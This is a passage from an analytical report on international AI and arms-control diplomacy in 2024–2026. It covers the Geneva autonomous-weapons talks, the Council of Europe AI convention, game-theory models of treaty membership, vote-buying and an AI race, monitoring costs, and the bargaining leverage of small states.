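These accounts are compatible. Russia seems to have led the procedural obstruction and the fight over the last few words, while the United States worked for a longer timetable and a non-binding result. When a text needs consensus, a second opponent has little reason to speak if the first is already blocking it, since it gets the same outcome without the blame. We don't know whether Washington would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had. Even so, the American position made isolating Russia less worthwhile, because the United States might have objected next.

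### Why the majority accepted the weaker text

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026. If the conference had failed to agree on a new one, the convention would have had no mandate to continue its work on autonomous weapons after more than ten years of talks. Opponents of a treaty could accept this more easily than its supporters could, which gave the opponents the stronger position as the night went on. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The new mandate lets the work continue, sets a date and leaves a binding protocol possible.

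The majority could also have left the convention and written a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines. Løvold and several campaigners now recommend this, and accepting the Geneva text does not prevent the majority from doing it later.

The main argument for staying is that a weak text accepted by the major military powers may do more good than a strong text without them. The behaviour of the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons matters most, and a ban among countries that own none would change little at first. The convention's ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed by consensus in 1995, supports this view. The United States, Russia and China all joined it, but armies had hardly begun to use such lasers, so these countries gave up less than they would by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons today.

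A strong treaty can influence a state outside it by making a weapon harder to defend in public or to use alongside allies. The United States did not join the 1997 landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, as KCLU notes. But the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Russia, which also stayed out of the treaty, has used them widely there.

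In 2011 the United States backed a protocol to this same convention that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 but allowed many newer ones. About 50 governments, many of them already parties to a stricter 2008 treaty, rejected it because they feared it would make the weapons it still allowed look acceptable. Their rejection kept the 2008 standard intact, but it also left the United States, Russia and China free of any treaty ban on the older weapons.

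The value of a weak text depends on whether it makes the major powers do something they would not do anyway. An otherwise vague treaty might still be very valuable if it required a human check that can stop an attack, or banned one class of weapon, but not if it only repeated existing law. It is too early to apply this test to the Geneva decision, because the major powers have agreed to a process but not yet to any limit on their weapons.

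### Private companies in the Council of Europe convention

In Geneva, Russia and the United States could block the text. The United States had no formal power to block the Council of Europe's convention on AI, because it is an observer and not a member. It still took part in the drafting, and it obtained a major change because the other countries wanted it to sign.

The change concerned how the convention applied to private companies. An early draft from 2023 covered AI systems whether a public authority or a company was responsible for them. The United States wanted the convention to bind public authorities and let each government decide whether to extend it to business. Britain and Canada reportedly took a similar position. The European Commission resisted because the EU was about to regulate companies through its own AI Act and did not want the first international AI treaty to leave them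 out. A draft published in December 2023 still contained several competing versions of the article on scope.

The news site Euractiv reported that the American position carried weight because the United States was home to the world's leading AI companies and negotiators wanted its signature. A convention meant for countries beyond Europe would look much less global without the United States. Civil society groups replied in open letters that this concession went too far, since companies build and operate most of the systems that affect people's rights. These groups had less access to the talks than before. Euractiv had reported in January 2023 that the drafting would move to a government-only group at the request of the United States, which did not want to show its negotiating position to outsiders.

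The final text, which the committee finished in March 2024, is a compromise. Under Article 3, a party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's main principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare which method it will use, and it can change its declaration later.

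The convention's article on private companies requires each party to address them in some way, whereas the original American proposal would have let a party ignore them altogether. Some critics called the article an opt-out, which is therefore not quite accurate. But it does not say what counts as an appropriate measure. A government might point to consumer law, rules for particular industries or perhaps even voluntary commitments by companies, and other parties would have difficulty proving that these were too weak. The convention also exempts activities that protect national security and excludes matters of national defence.

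The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, alongside Britain, Norway, Israel, the EU and others. Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay have signed since. As of late October 2026, only the EU has ratified it. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to private companies through the AI Act, so the weaker option does not reduce protection there.

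### Weakening a treaty without joining it

A state can influence a treaty it never joins because negotiators settle the wording before governments decide whether to be bound. During the talks, the state can use a veto or the prospect of joining to win changes. If it then refuses to ratify, the changes remain in the text. The state may have negotiated in good faith, since an American president, for example, can sign a treaty that the Senate will not approve or that the next president does not want.

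The United States rejected the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on mining the deep seabed in 1982. Other governments changed those rules in 1994, largely to meet American objections. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. The concession still helped, because Germany, Britain, France and Japan then joined.

A concession to a state is worth making if q × g is greater than c, where c is the value the text loses through the concession, g is the value it gains if the state joins, and q is the probability that the concession leads the state to join. If the concession takes 20 points of value from the text and membership would add 60, the state must be more than one-third likely to join because of the change. For a country whose legislature often refuses treaties, negotiators should base q on its record of ratification, not on its delegates' promises.

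Negotiators can also reduce c. Article 3 of the AI convention does this to some extent, because it lets the EU choose the stricter method while another party chooses the weaker one. Putting a concession in a declaration limits its effect to the states that use it, whereas deleting an obligation removes it for everyone. Negotiators could go further by offering the exception only to states that ratify within, say, three years, so that it would expire if the state that asked for it stayed out.

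This would not have solved the problem in Geneva, where Russia could veto the conditions as well. States that want a treaty could still insist that delegations explain their objections in open session, and they could publish each draft with the names of those who asked for changes. They could also keep a complete strong draft ready, backed by as many governments as possible, so that the bracketed text is not the only one. Opponents would then know that if they kept blocking the text in 2028, others might adopt the stronger version without them.

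## Calculating whether a state will join under pressure

A government under pressure has to weigh what an agreement is worth to it, what carrying it out would cost, what other members would pay it to join, and what the outside power might do in either case. A simple condition puts all of these on one scale. A state joins if

V + S − C − pT ≥ F + qO

The left side is what the state can expect from joining, and the right side is what it can expect from staying out.

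| Letter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of membership | 10 |
| S | Side payments: money, technology or other help in return for joining | 2 |
| C | Cost of complying | 4 |
| T | Penalty the outside power threatens for joining | 10 |
| p | Probability that it carries out the penalty | 0.3 |
| F | Gain from free riding: enjoying the benefits of an agreement without joining it or bearing its costs | 3 |
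| O | Reward the outside power offers for staying out | 6 |
| q | Probability that it pays the reward | 0.5 |

The condition is an illustration, with unmeasured values and arbitrary units. With the example numbers, joining gives 10 + 2 − 4 − 3 = 5 and staying out gives 3 + 3 = 6, so the state stays out. If its lawyers conclude that the penalty is less likely than they thought, and p falls to 0.2, joining also gives 6. Raising side payments from 2 to 3 instead has the same effect. Either change makes the two options equal, and any further improvement would make the state prefer to join.

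Without any pressure, the state would join, by 8 to 3. It would also join if it faced only the threat (5 to 3) or only the offer (8 to 6), but the two together keep it out. An investigator who found evidence of the threat but not of the offer might therefore conclude that the state had enough reason to join and must have stayed out for domestic reasons.

An outside power gives up less when a threat works than when an offer of equal expected value does. If a state stays out because of a threat, there is no penalty to carry out, but if it stays out because of an offer, the outside power has to deliver what it promised or lose its reputation for doing so. This gives the outside power a reason to try threats first, at least against states whose goodwill it can do without.

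A foreign ministry will rarely know whether p is 0.2 or 0.3, but it can work out the highest p at which joining still makes sense, which is (V + S − C − F − qO) / T. In the example this is 2/10, so the ministry needs to judge whether the chance of the penalty is above one in five. The signs of a credible threat in the shipping and military aid cases (a named penalty, a legal basis, little harm to the sender and a record of similar penalties) can help it do so.

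The formula treats a 30 per cent chance of losing 10 as equal to a certain loss of 3. A country with one main export market may fear the risk more than the certain loss, and should use a higher T. The numbers also depend on who is deciding. If an official fears that relatives will lose their visas, the penalty may be large for that official and close to zero for the country.

V and F also depend on what other states do. When more states join a treaty that reduces a shared danger, the treaty is worth more, but so is staying outside and benefiting from the reduced danger.

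### Why lasting treaties are often small or weak

No court or police force can make a state stay in a treaty it wants to leave. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for treaties that hold without outside enforcement. In such a treaty, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He concluded from two models that these treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource they are meant to protect.

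FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, sets out an example of Barrett's with ten identical countries that can each reduce a shared pollutant. Every country gains 10 for each unit that any country removes. A country's own cost is one-eighth of the square of the amount it removes, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone removes 40 units. Treaty members choose the amount that is best for the group, so each removes 40 units times the number of members.

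| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Everyone would be best off if all ten countries joined the treaty, but it stops growing at three members. A country outside a two-member treaty earns 4,600 and would earn the same as its third member, so FAO assumes it joins. A country outside a three-member treaty earns 6,200 but would earn only 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out.

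As membership grows, the benefit of joining rises more slowly than the cost. When a country becomes member number k, it removes 40(k − 1) more units than before, and the existing members together respond by removing another 40(k − 1). The new member gains 800(k − 1), but its own costs rise by 200(k² − 1). Its net gain is therefore 200(k − 1)(3 − k), which is positive for the second member, zero for the third and negative for all later ones.

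The three-member treaty achieves only about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. With 100 countries instead of ten, the same formulas still give a treaty with three members, but it achieves about 0.1 per cent of the gain.

A treaty can have many more members if it achieves little. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) shows this with a simpler model, in which each country either cooperates or does not. Suppose that each of ten countries can spend 9.5 to give all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. If every country does so, each gains 0.5. If one country leaves, the other nine would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they stop. The country that left then gets nothing, so it has a reason to stay.

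Now suppose the cost is only 4.5. Full cooperation is worth 5.5 to each country. If one country leaves, the other nine still gain 4.5 each by cooperating, so they continue, and the country that left gets a benefit of 9 without contributing. More countries leave until only five remain, when one more departure would end the treaty. The members' threat to stop cooperating is credible only when they gain very little by continuing. Barrett concludes that the world's 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only if the total gains are small, unless the treaty changes the incentives, for example through trade measures.

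States can do somewhat better if they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a free rider later. In one of FAO's examples of such a model, full cooperation can hold among up to 67 countries, but the model does not predict what happens with more countries.

A state's absence from an agreement does not by itself show that it was pressured. In FAO's example, seven of the ten countries stay out although nobody has threatened or paid them. An outside power would waste its money paying those seven to stay out. It would do better to approach the third member, which gains nothing from membership and would leave for a very small reward.

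The models fit some AI agreements better than others. A summit declaration requires almost nothing of its signatories, so a state gains little by free riding on it. A treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day, would require much more of the countries that build them, and countries outside it would share in the added safety. But the treaty's prospects depend on how many countries could undermine it, and few can currently build such systems. In FAO's example, both countries join when only two share the problem. A treaty among two or three AI powers could therefore achieve a great deal, as long as developers could not move their data centres to a country outside it.

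Assuming that all countries are identical also makes the results too pessimistic for some states. A country that expects unusually large benefits may join even though others free ride. FAO notes that such differences between countries make it easier to see how a treaty gets started.

### Buying a vote for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control the vote to adopt a treaty at almost no cost if it can pay more for a decisive vote than for other votes. Controlling the vote therefore doesn't have to cost more than persuading a single state.

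Suppose five states each value a treaty at 10, and three yes votes are enough to pass it. An outsider promises each state 11 for a no vote that is decisive and 0.1 for a no vote that isn't. The table shows what one state gets, depending on how the other four vote.

| Yes votes among the other four | It votes yes | It votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 or 4 | 10 | 10.1 |

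Voting no is better in every row, so all five states vote no and the treaty fails. None of the votes was decisive, because changing any one would still have left four against. The outsider pays 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, while the five states together lose a treaty worth 50 to them.

A state that could decide the outcome alone would demand more than 10 for its vote. In a group, each state knows that the treaty may pass or fail regardless of its vote, so it sells that vote for less than it is worth to the group. The outsider must still appear rich enough to keep its promises, because if two states voted yes, each of the other three would have cast a decisive no vote, and the outsider would owe them 33 in total.

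This depends on four assumptions. The outsider must be able to see how each state voted, since otherwise it cannot tell whose vote was decisive. The states must believe that the outsider will pay. They must care only about the result and the money, and not about how they voted. They must also be unable to make a binding agreement with each other, because a state that had only promised the others to vote yes would still do better by voting no.

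*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004), an earlier version of the paper, calculates how the price changes when these assumptions fail. If the outsider can only offer a flat price for a no vote, or cannot see individual votes because the ballot is secret, it must fully compensate a majority. In the example, it would pay three states slightly more than 10 each, or about 30 in total. If each government loses 1 at home for being seen to vote against the treaty, the outsider must cover that loss for all five, raising its total payment from 0.5 to about 5.5.

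States that can make binding agreements can raise the price much further, for instance by agreeing in advance that anyone who votes no must compensate the rest. A rival bidder also breaks the scheme, so it matters whether the treaty's supporters are ready to make counteroffers. But Dal Bó notes that control can still cost almost nothing if even a small cost deters rivals from bidding.

He also finds that a unanimity rule defeats the scheme, because it makes every vote decisive. This applies when the outsider wants a proposal to pass. Unanimity helps an outsider that wants to block a treaty, as the consensus rule in Geneva does.

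The outsider can also save money by making states believe the matter is already settled. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a later study, finds that bribing more voters than necessary makes each of them less likely to be decisive, so each accepts a smaller bribe. It cites testimony that Hoffa wanted jurors he was trying to bribe to think he had already bought the others. A delegation told by an outside power that everyone else has agreed to vote no should therefore call the other delegations before believing it.

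None of the treaty cases described so far involved a payment that depended on whether a vote was decisive, but similar reasoning applies to threats. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to a state, which thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its vote will decide whether the treaty passes. Its vote is worth 0.2 to it, so an expected penalty of 0.3 is enough to change its vote. By this reasoning, a government that thought the result of the IMO's October 2025 vote was settled had little reason to oppose Washington. Even so, 49 states voted to go ahead. Some probably expected a close result, but others may have cared about being seen on that side. If so, Dal Bó's assumption about voters' motives is too narrow for many governments.

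### Why ratification is harder to buy

A state that votes against a treaty may still get it if the others pass it, as the bottom row of the table shows. But a state gives up membership if it refuses to ratify, whatever the others do. It loses any funds, technology or voting rights reserved for members and keeps only the benefits that also reach outsiders, so the outside power has to make up for this loss in each state separately.

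In the example at the start, joining is worth 8 without pressure and staying out is worth 3, so an outside power needs expected penalties and rewards worth more than 5 to keep the state out. For five such states it would need more than 25, compared with the 0.5 that could defeat an adoption vote. Ratification also takes months or years, so a government can wait to see whether the outside power punishes the first states to ratify.

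If a treaty gives members almost nothing that outsiders do not also get, a government loses little by leaving ratification to others, and a small reward may be enough to keep it out. A ratification can also be decisive if it is the last one a treaty needs to take effect. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, an outside power gains more from keeping out governments that could supply that last ratification than from keeping out those that would ratify later.

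### The race for an AI lead

For some governments, the largest reward for staying out of an AI agreement could be a strategic advantage over their rivals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) offers a way to calculate whether a leading AI power would give up the chance of that advantage. The guarantees are a proposed technology in which a special processor on each AI chip would let other countries check how the owner uses the chip.

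Their model has two rival powers or blocs, which either keep to an agreement on AI or race each other. Each side prefers to cooperate if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

The 1 on the right is U(C), the value of cooperation, in which both sides avoid the main risks and roughly keep their current balance of power. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so a U(W) of 1.5 means that a state values winning 50% more than cooperating. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control of AI systems. P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement. Losing and catastrophe both have a value of zero.

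Aarne and Petrie use the same condition for the decision to enter an agreement. Here the sides may start from unequal positions, and P(W | D), a state's chance of winning outside the agreement, is higher for a state that is already ahead.

They use example values of at most 1.5 for U(W) and at least 0.1 for P(doom). The U(W) value is a compromise between states that want as much power and territory as they can get and states that mainly want to keep what they have. They support the P(doom) value with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They expect the risk to be higher if countries do not coordinate. With values of exactly 1.5 and 0.1, a state prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent.

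They then consider a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning and conclude that joining may still be in its interest given plausible values. At the example values, staying out is worth slightly more than cooperation, at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 compared with 1. If P(doom) is 0.2, however, staying out is worth only 0.96. With the other values unchanged, the state prefers to join if P(doom) is above about 0.17 or if U(W) is below about 1.39. The weaker side could also offer concessions that make cooperation more valuable to the leader. In this case, they would need to raise its value by just over 8 per cent.

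If the risk is high enough, a state should cooperate even if it is certain to win. The paper gives the risk threshold as 1/U(W), but its own condition implies 1 − 1/U(W), which is one-third when U(W) is 1.5.

The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. A government that believes a catastrophe is very unlikely and values dominance at 2 would stay out even if its chance of winning were only slightly better than half. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic. Most states would rather lose to a human rival than to an AI system, and allowing for this makes racing somewhat more attractive.

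### When an ally is promised a share

Most governments will never lead the AI race, but an outside power might promise them a share of its gains, such as early access to its best models, investment or military protection. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals, but their condition can be extended to an ally that another state asks to stay out.

Suppose the ally's partner has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The chance that the partner wins without a catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the ally were certain to receive a share of the winnings that raised its position to 1.5, staying out would be worth 1.08 to it, as it was to the leader. If the share raised its position only to 1.2, staying out would be worth about 0.86, and the ally would do better to join, because it would bear the same risk of catastrophe as the winner for a smaller gain.

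The ally must also consider that the winner may not hand over the promised share. Let h be the probability that it does, and suppose the ally is left with 0.5 if it does not, because it now depends on a dominant power that owes it nothing. Staying out is then worth 0.72 × (0.5 + h), which exceeds 1 only if h is above 0.89, so the ally has to be almost 90 per cent sure of receiving its share, even when that share is generous.

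This comparison assumes that the ally's decision affects whether there is a race. If the two leading powers will race whatever the ally does, it faces the same risk of catastrophe inside the agreement as outside it. Its main question is then whether the winner would treat it better as a friend than as a member of a treaty the winner opposed. Even a doubtful promise of better treatment may keep it out. A power outside the agreement therefore has an interest in persuading its allies that nobody can stop the race.

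An ally can do little to enforce such a promise once its partner has won the lead. As FAO points out, the International Court of Justice cannot force a state to appear before it or to accept a punishment. The ally has also already done its part, because the agreement it stayed out of has failed or no longer matters. A promise of 10,000 chips is easy to check, but a promise to share the benefits of an AI lead is harder to check because it could mean free access to a model or a discount on one.

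Dal Bó suggests that promises can be credible when an outsider expects to deal with many committees and wants to be known for paying. That fits many offers between states, since a government that cheats one partner will find it harder to persuade the next. But a decisive lead in AI could remove this reason to keep promises, because a country that has won one needs fewer favours from others. A larger victory would give it more to share but less need to share it. The extra American aid to temporary members of the Security Council likewise faded once they left.

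A winner might still keep its promise. Its lead may be partial, so it still needs its allies' minerals, factories or military bases, and its citizens may object to abandoning old allies. These reasons apply more to a long-standing ally with something the winner needs than to a small state whose only contribution was staying out of a treaty.

An ally can therefore value the part of a reward that arrives now separately from the part that depends on victory. In the first example, a reward of 6 with a 50 per cent chance of payment was worth 3. Suppose instead that 1 of the 6 arrives immediately and the other 5 has a 10 per cent chance of being paid after the race. The offer is then worth 1.5, staying out is worth 4.5, and the state joins.

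A treaty might offer a more enforceable share of AI's benefits. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips whose operating rules expire unless a group of approving states renews them. They note that some could see the power to withhold approval as useful for making other states share the benefits of AI fairly. An ally with that power would still have some leverage after its partner took the lead. But such chips remain a proposal, and a state with a hidden stock of ordinary chips could avoid the restriction.

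### The cost of checking that others comply

A state that joins an AI agreement also has to trust that the other members are not secretly breaking it. The joining condition should include the cost of checking this in C. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that two rival powers can sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI development only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs each power no more than that power gains from cooperating.

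In his example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. Each country therefore gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Monitoring is sufficient if it has a 32 per cent chance of discovering a violation in time for the other side to respond. A country that is caught ends up in the race, so at those odds attempting a secret advance is worth no more on average than cooperating. At the start of the pause, this much monitoring costs each country about 0.86.

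The cost of monitoring rises during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need less than six. Inspectors would therefore have to find the violation sooner, which takes more intensive monitoring. By month 24, the required monitoring costs about 1.8, more than the 1.5 that each country gains.

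In this example the agreement can last until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would not agree to a pause at all. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The level of monitoring is only enough to remove the incentive to cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it, which many governments would consider far too high.

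Monitoring also leaves members less able to resist pressure, because monitoring and pressure both reduce the gain from staying in the agreement. In Gan's example, after paying for monitoring, each country is about 0.64 better off inside the agreement than outside it at the start. The difference falls to 0.30 at month 12 and 0.04 at month 18. A reward or threat that would have failed in the first month could be enough to make a member leave by month 18.

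## What a small state can bargain with

A small government under pressure often has something that the outside power or the treaty's supporters want, such as a vote, a mineral or a site for data centres. It may be able to use that asset to negotiate a smaller penalty for joining or a larger side payment.

### When an asset gives leverage

An asset gives a state leverage if it is hard to replace, the state can withhold it and tolerate the consequences, and the other side knows this.

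The first condition limits how much the state can ask for. Suppose a company would save $200 million a year by building a data centre in one country instead of its second choice. Even if the centre is worth billions to the company, the host cannot extract more than $200 million a year, because above that the company would build elsewhere. The second condition determines whether anyone believes the host. If turning the company away would cost the country $50 million a year in taxes and wages, it will do so only over something it values more than that. A company that thinks the host is bluffing will offer very little, even if the host is serious.

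### Votes and chairs

Every member of the UN General Assembly or the International Maritime Organization (IMO) has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much voting power as the United States. But a single vote is hard to replace only when the result is close. The IMO's adjournment in October 2025 would have failed if four of its supporters had voted the other way, so a handful of states could have demanded something in return for their votes. A ratification can be worth even more if a treaty cannot take effect without it, as was the case with Russia's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol.

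An equal vote gives a small state little leverage if the organisation avoids voting. In December 2026 the IMO postponed its decision on shipping emissions again, this time without a recorded vote, although World Resources Institute attributes the deadlock to a handful of countries. Simon Kofe, Tuvalu's transport minister, told the meeting that small states must be able to "rely on the Rules and on their correct application", according to Islands Business' *Pacific warns IMO against weakening shipping climate framework*.

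Chairing talks can give a small country more influence than its vote does. Costa Rica, which has about five million people and no frontier AI company, led the 2025 negotiations on the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue together with Spain. Chairs propose compromise wording, choose whom to consult and decide when to test for agreement. But they lose some freedom to argue for their own country, and they cannot overrule an objection. The UN panel covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. In Geneva, the Swiss chair could not keep the word "negotiate" against Russia's opposition.

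### Minerals, electricity and chokepoints

Indonesia mines about 60 per cent of the world's nickel. In January 2020 it banned exports of unprocessed ore, and foreign companies that wanted the metal built smelters there. The European Union won a case against the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to a body that no longer had any judges, and kept the ban. Even a country as large as Indonesia has limited leverage. Chinese companies own most of the new refining capacity. Buyers who have paid a high price for a mineral also have a reason to look for substitutes, and many battery makers have switched to designs that need no nickel.

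Cheap electricity has become more valuable because data centres use so much of it and, as Business Standard notes, have become politically contentious in the United States. But the host's grid has to meet that demand. In Ireland, data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. A host can tax or regulate a data centre more easily once it is built, because the company can no longer take the project elsewhere, although the host may still need American export licences to replace the chips.

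A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that almost every producer depends on. The best-known one in AI is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2019, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship such a machine to China lapse. No other country could supply one, but the machines contain American parts, including the light source, so Washington has its own legal power to restrict their export. The Dutch used their leverage at the request of a larger power, and no public record shows that they got anything in return.

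### Ship registries and dealing with both blocs

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register ships with more than 40 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity. Large ship registries have given small states legal weight since the early days of the International Maritime Organization. In 1959 its members left Liberia and Panama off the Maritime Safety Committee, although its rules reserved most seats for the largest ship-owning nations and the two countries ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. The organisation asked the International Court of Justice whether this was lawful. In 1960 the court decided, by nine votes to five, that it was not, and the organisation formed a new committee.

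A registry is a fragile asset because shipowners can leave it quickly. Companies based in Virginia also run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries, which makes it harder for either country to use its fleet against the United States. A registry helps in talks on AI only if a state trades support in one forum for support in another.

States can also bargain with the option of dealing with both blocs, as Kazakhstan did by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Business Standard that Beijing's need for partners gives power to what he called "swing countries". The option loses value when one side demands exclusivity, as the US State Department did in October 2026. Its value also depends on whether the country could switch. A government whose ministries run on one supplier's chips and cloud services can threaten to leave for the other, but the threat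 is weaker if both suppliers know the move would be slow.

### Kazakhstan and the Netherlands compared

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people and the Netherlands about 18 million. They hold very different assets.

Kazakhstan produces roughly 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium and can offer sites in its planned "data centre valley". The uranium is hard to replace quickly, but power companies usually keep enough fuel in stock to wait out a short dispute. The data-centre sites are easier to replace, since many countries offer land and power. Kazakhstan's electricity is also in short supply, despite its low price. The country generated about 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 and used about 120. One gigawatt of data centres running all year would need another 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 7 per cent of national use.

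Kazakhstan can withhold small amounts of these assets with little harm to itself, for example by delaying a mining licence or giving the next data-centre site to a rival. Both Washington and Beijing have courted it, so they know what it has. But China is a major investor there, and a serious break with either power would hurt the country far more than delaying a licence would. Its leverage is therefore small, but enough to win better terms on a project or some patience about its double membership. It probably couldn't make either power drop an important demand.

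ASML's chipmaking machines meet the first condition more easily than anything Kazakhstan has, because no other company sells a comparable machine. The Dutch company's sales were about €33 billion in 2025, and China accounted for around a third of its machine sales. But if Washington threatened the Netherlands over an AI treaty, the Dutch could respond only by stopping deliveries to the factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that make American companies' chips. This would first hurt friendly countries and ASML, the most valuable Dutch company. The Netherlands also relies on American protection through NATO.

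A dispute in 2025 showed how quickly the damage can become too great for a state that is strong in one part of the chip supply chain but exposed in another. That autumn the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

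Kazakhstan has an asset it can use in small ways. The Netherlands has a much stronger one, but it would struggle to bear the consequences of using it alone. Its position would improve greatly if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany backed it, since they could share those consequences.

### Tuvalu's threat to go to court

Courts can hear a small state's case even if a larger power does not want to discuss the subject, but winning may not change the larger power's behavior. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won a World Trade Organization case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it $21 million a year in trade retaliation. The United States kept its restrictions, and Antigua could do little because higher barriers to American goods would mostly have hurt its own consumers.

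Before the IMO's December 2026 delay was final, Kofe told the meeting that Tuvalu and other countries were considering going to two courts, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears maritime disputes, and the International Court of Justice, according to Ship & Bunker's *Pacific Island States Consider Approaching International Judicial Bodies Over NZF Delays* (2026). "We would much rather the answer came from here," he added. He also warned that if others kept trying to dismantle the agreed framework, Tuvalu would bring back its own proposal for a levy on emissions.

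This order made sense, since a threat to go to court can only influence a meeting that has not yet decided, but the threat did not prevent the delay. That Friday, Kofe said Tuvalu would consider "taking the fight elsewhere", according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). He named both courts again in the statement that Arab News quotes.

The strength of the threat depends on whom Tuvalu could sue. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and Saudi Arabia never gave one. The Law of the Sea Convention has compulsory procedures for settling disputes, but the United States is not a party. Saudi Arabia is, but Tuvalu would have to show that asking for a postponement or proposing weaker rules breached a duty under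 the convention.

An advisory opinion is the easier route. It answers a legal question without needing any particular state's consent, but it is not binding. The International Court of Justice gave one on climate change in July 2025, after Vanuatu led the campaign for it at the UN General Assembly. In May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states that Tuvalu co-founded, the Tribunal had already advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution and that states must take all necessary measures against them. A further opinion could address what these duties require inside the IMO. The IMO could request it, as it requested one on the committee seats in 1959, but only if enough of the members who had just postponed the decision agreed.

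Tuvalu has modest leverage here. Opponents of the framework risk an embarrassing court opinion and perhaps weaker arguments in later national court cases, but not an order to vote differently. Still, Tuvalu would need few resources to carry out the threat with partners, and its earlier record in court makes the threat believable.

### Pooling among small islands

The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, is the oldest lasting example of pooling in climate talks. Of its 39 members, 37 belong to the UN and together hold 19 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly. Members share experts and agree on common positions, so a government that sends two people to a conference does not have to follow every meeting itself. In 1994 the alliance put forward the first draft of a protocol to the UN climate convention. Two decades later its campaign helped put the aim of limiting warming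 to 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement, against the wishes of several large oil producers.

The alliance was united on temperature because every member loses land or fresh water as the sea rises. Its members' interests differed on the shipping charge. Tuvalu and Vanuatu wanted stronger rules, while the Bahamas and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which have ship registers, voted for delay in 2025. Singapore, also a member, depends on its port. An outside power could split such a group without threatening every member, because the members with the most to lose already had reasons to leave.

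Smaller groups agree more easily but have fewer votes. In March 2026 Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru, Palau, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu proposed tightening the IMO's efficiency ratings, which grade ships from A to E by their emissions relative to the transport work they do. They also asked other members not to reopen the Net-Zero Framework, which they called a "fragile compromise", according to Ship & Bunker's *Pacific Islands Push IMO to Tighten CII Amid Net-Zero Framework Delay*. The seven states could put a proposal on the agenda, but they could not withhold anything the other members needed. Nine months later the IMO postponed its decision on the framework again, and by then members were also discussing a weaker alternative.

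### The call begun by Finland and Norway

In September 2026 Norway and Finland, two small, rich countries, tried to pool support on AI. On 16 September, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with colleagues abroad. He said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters.

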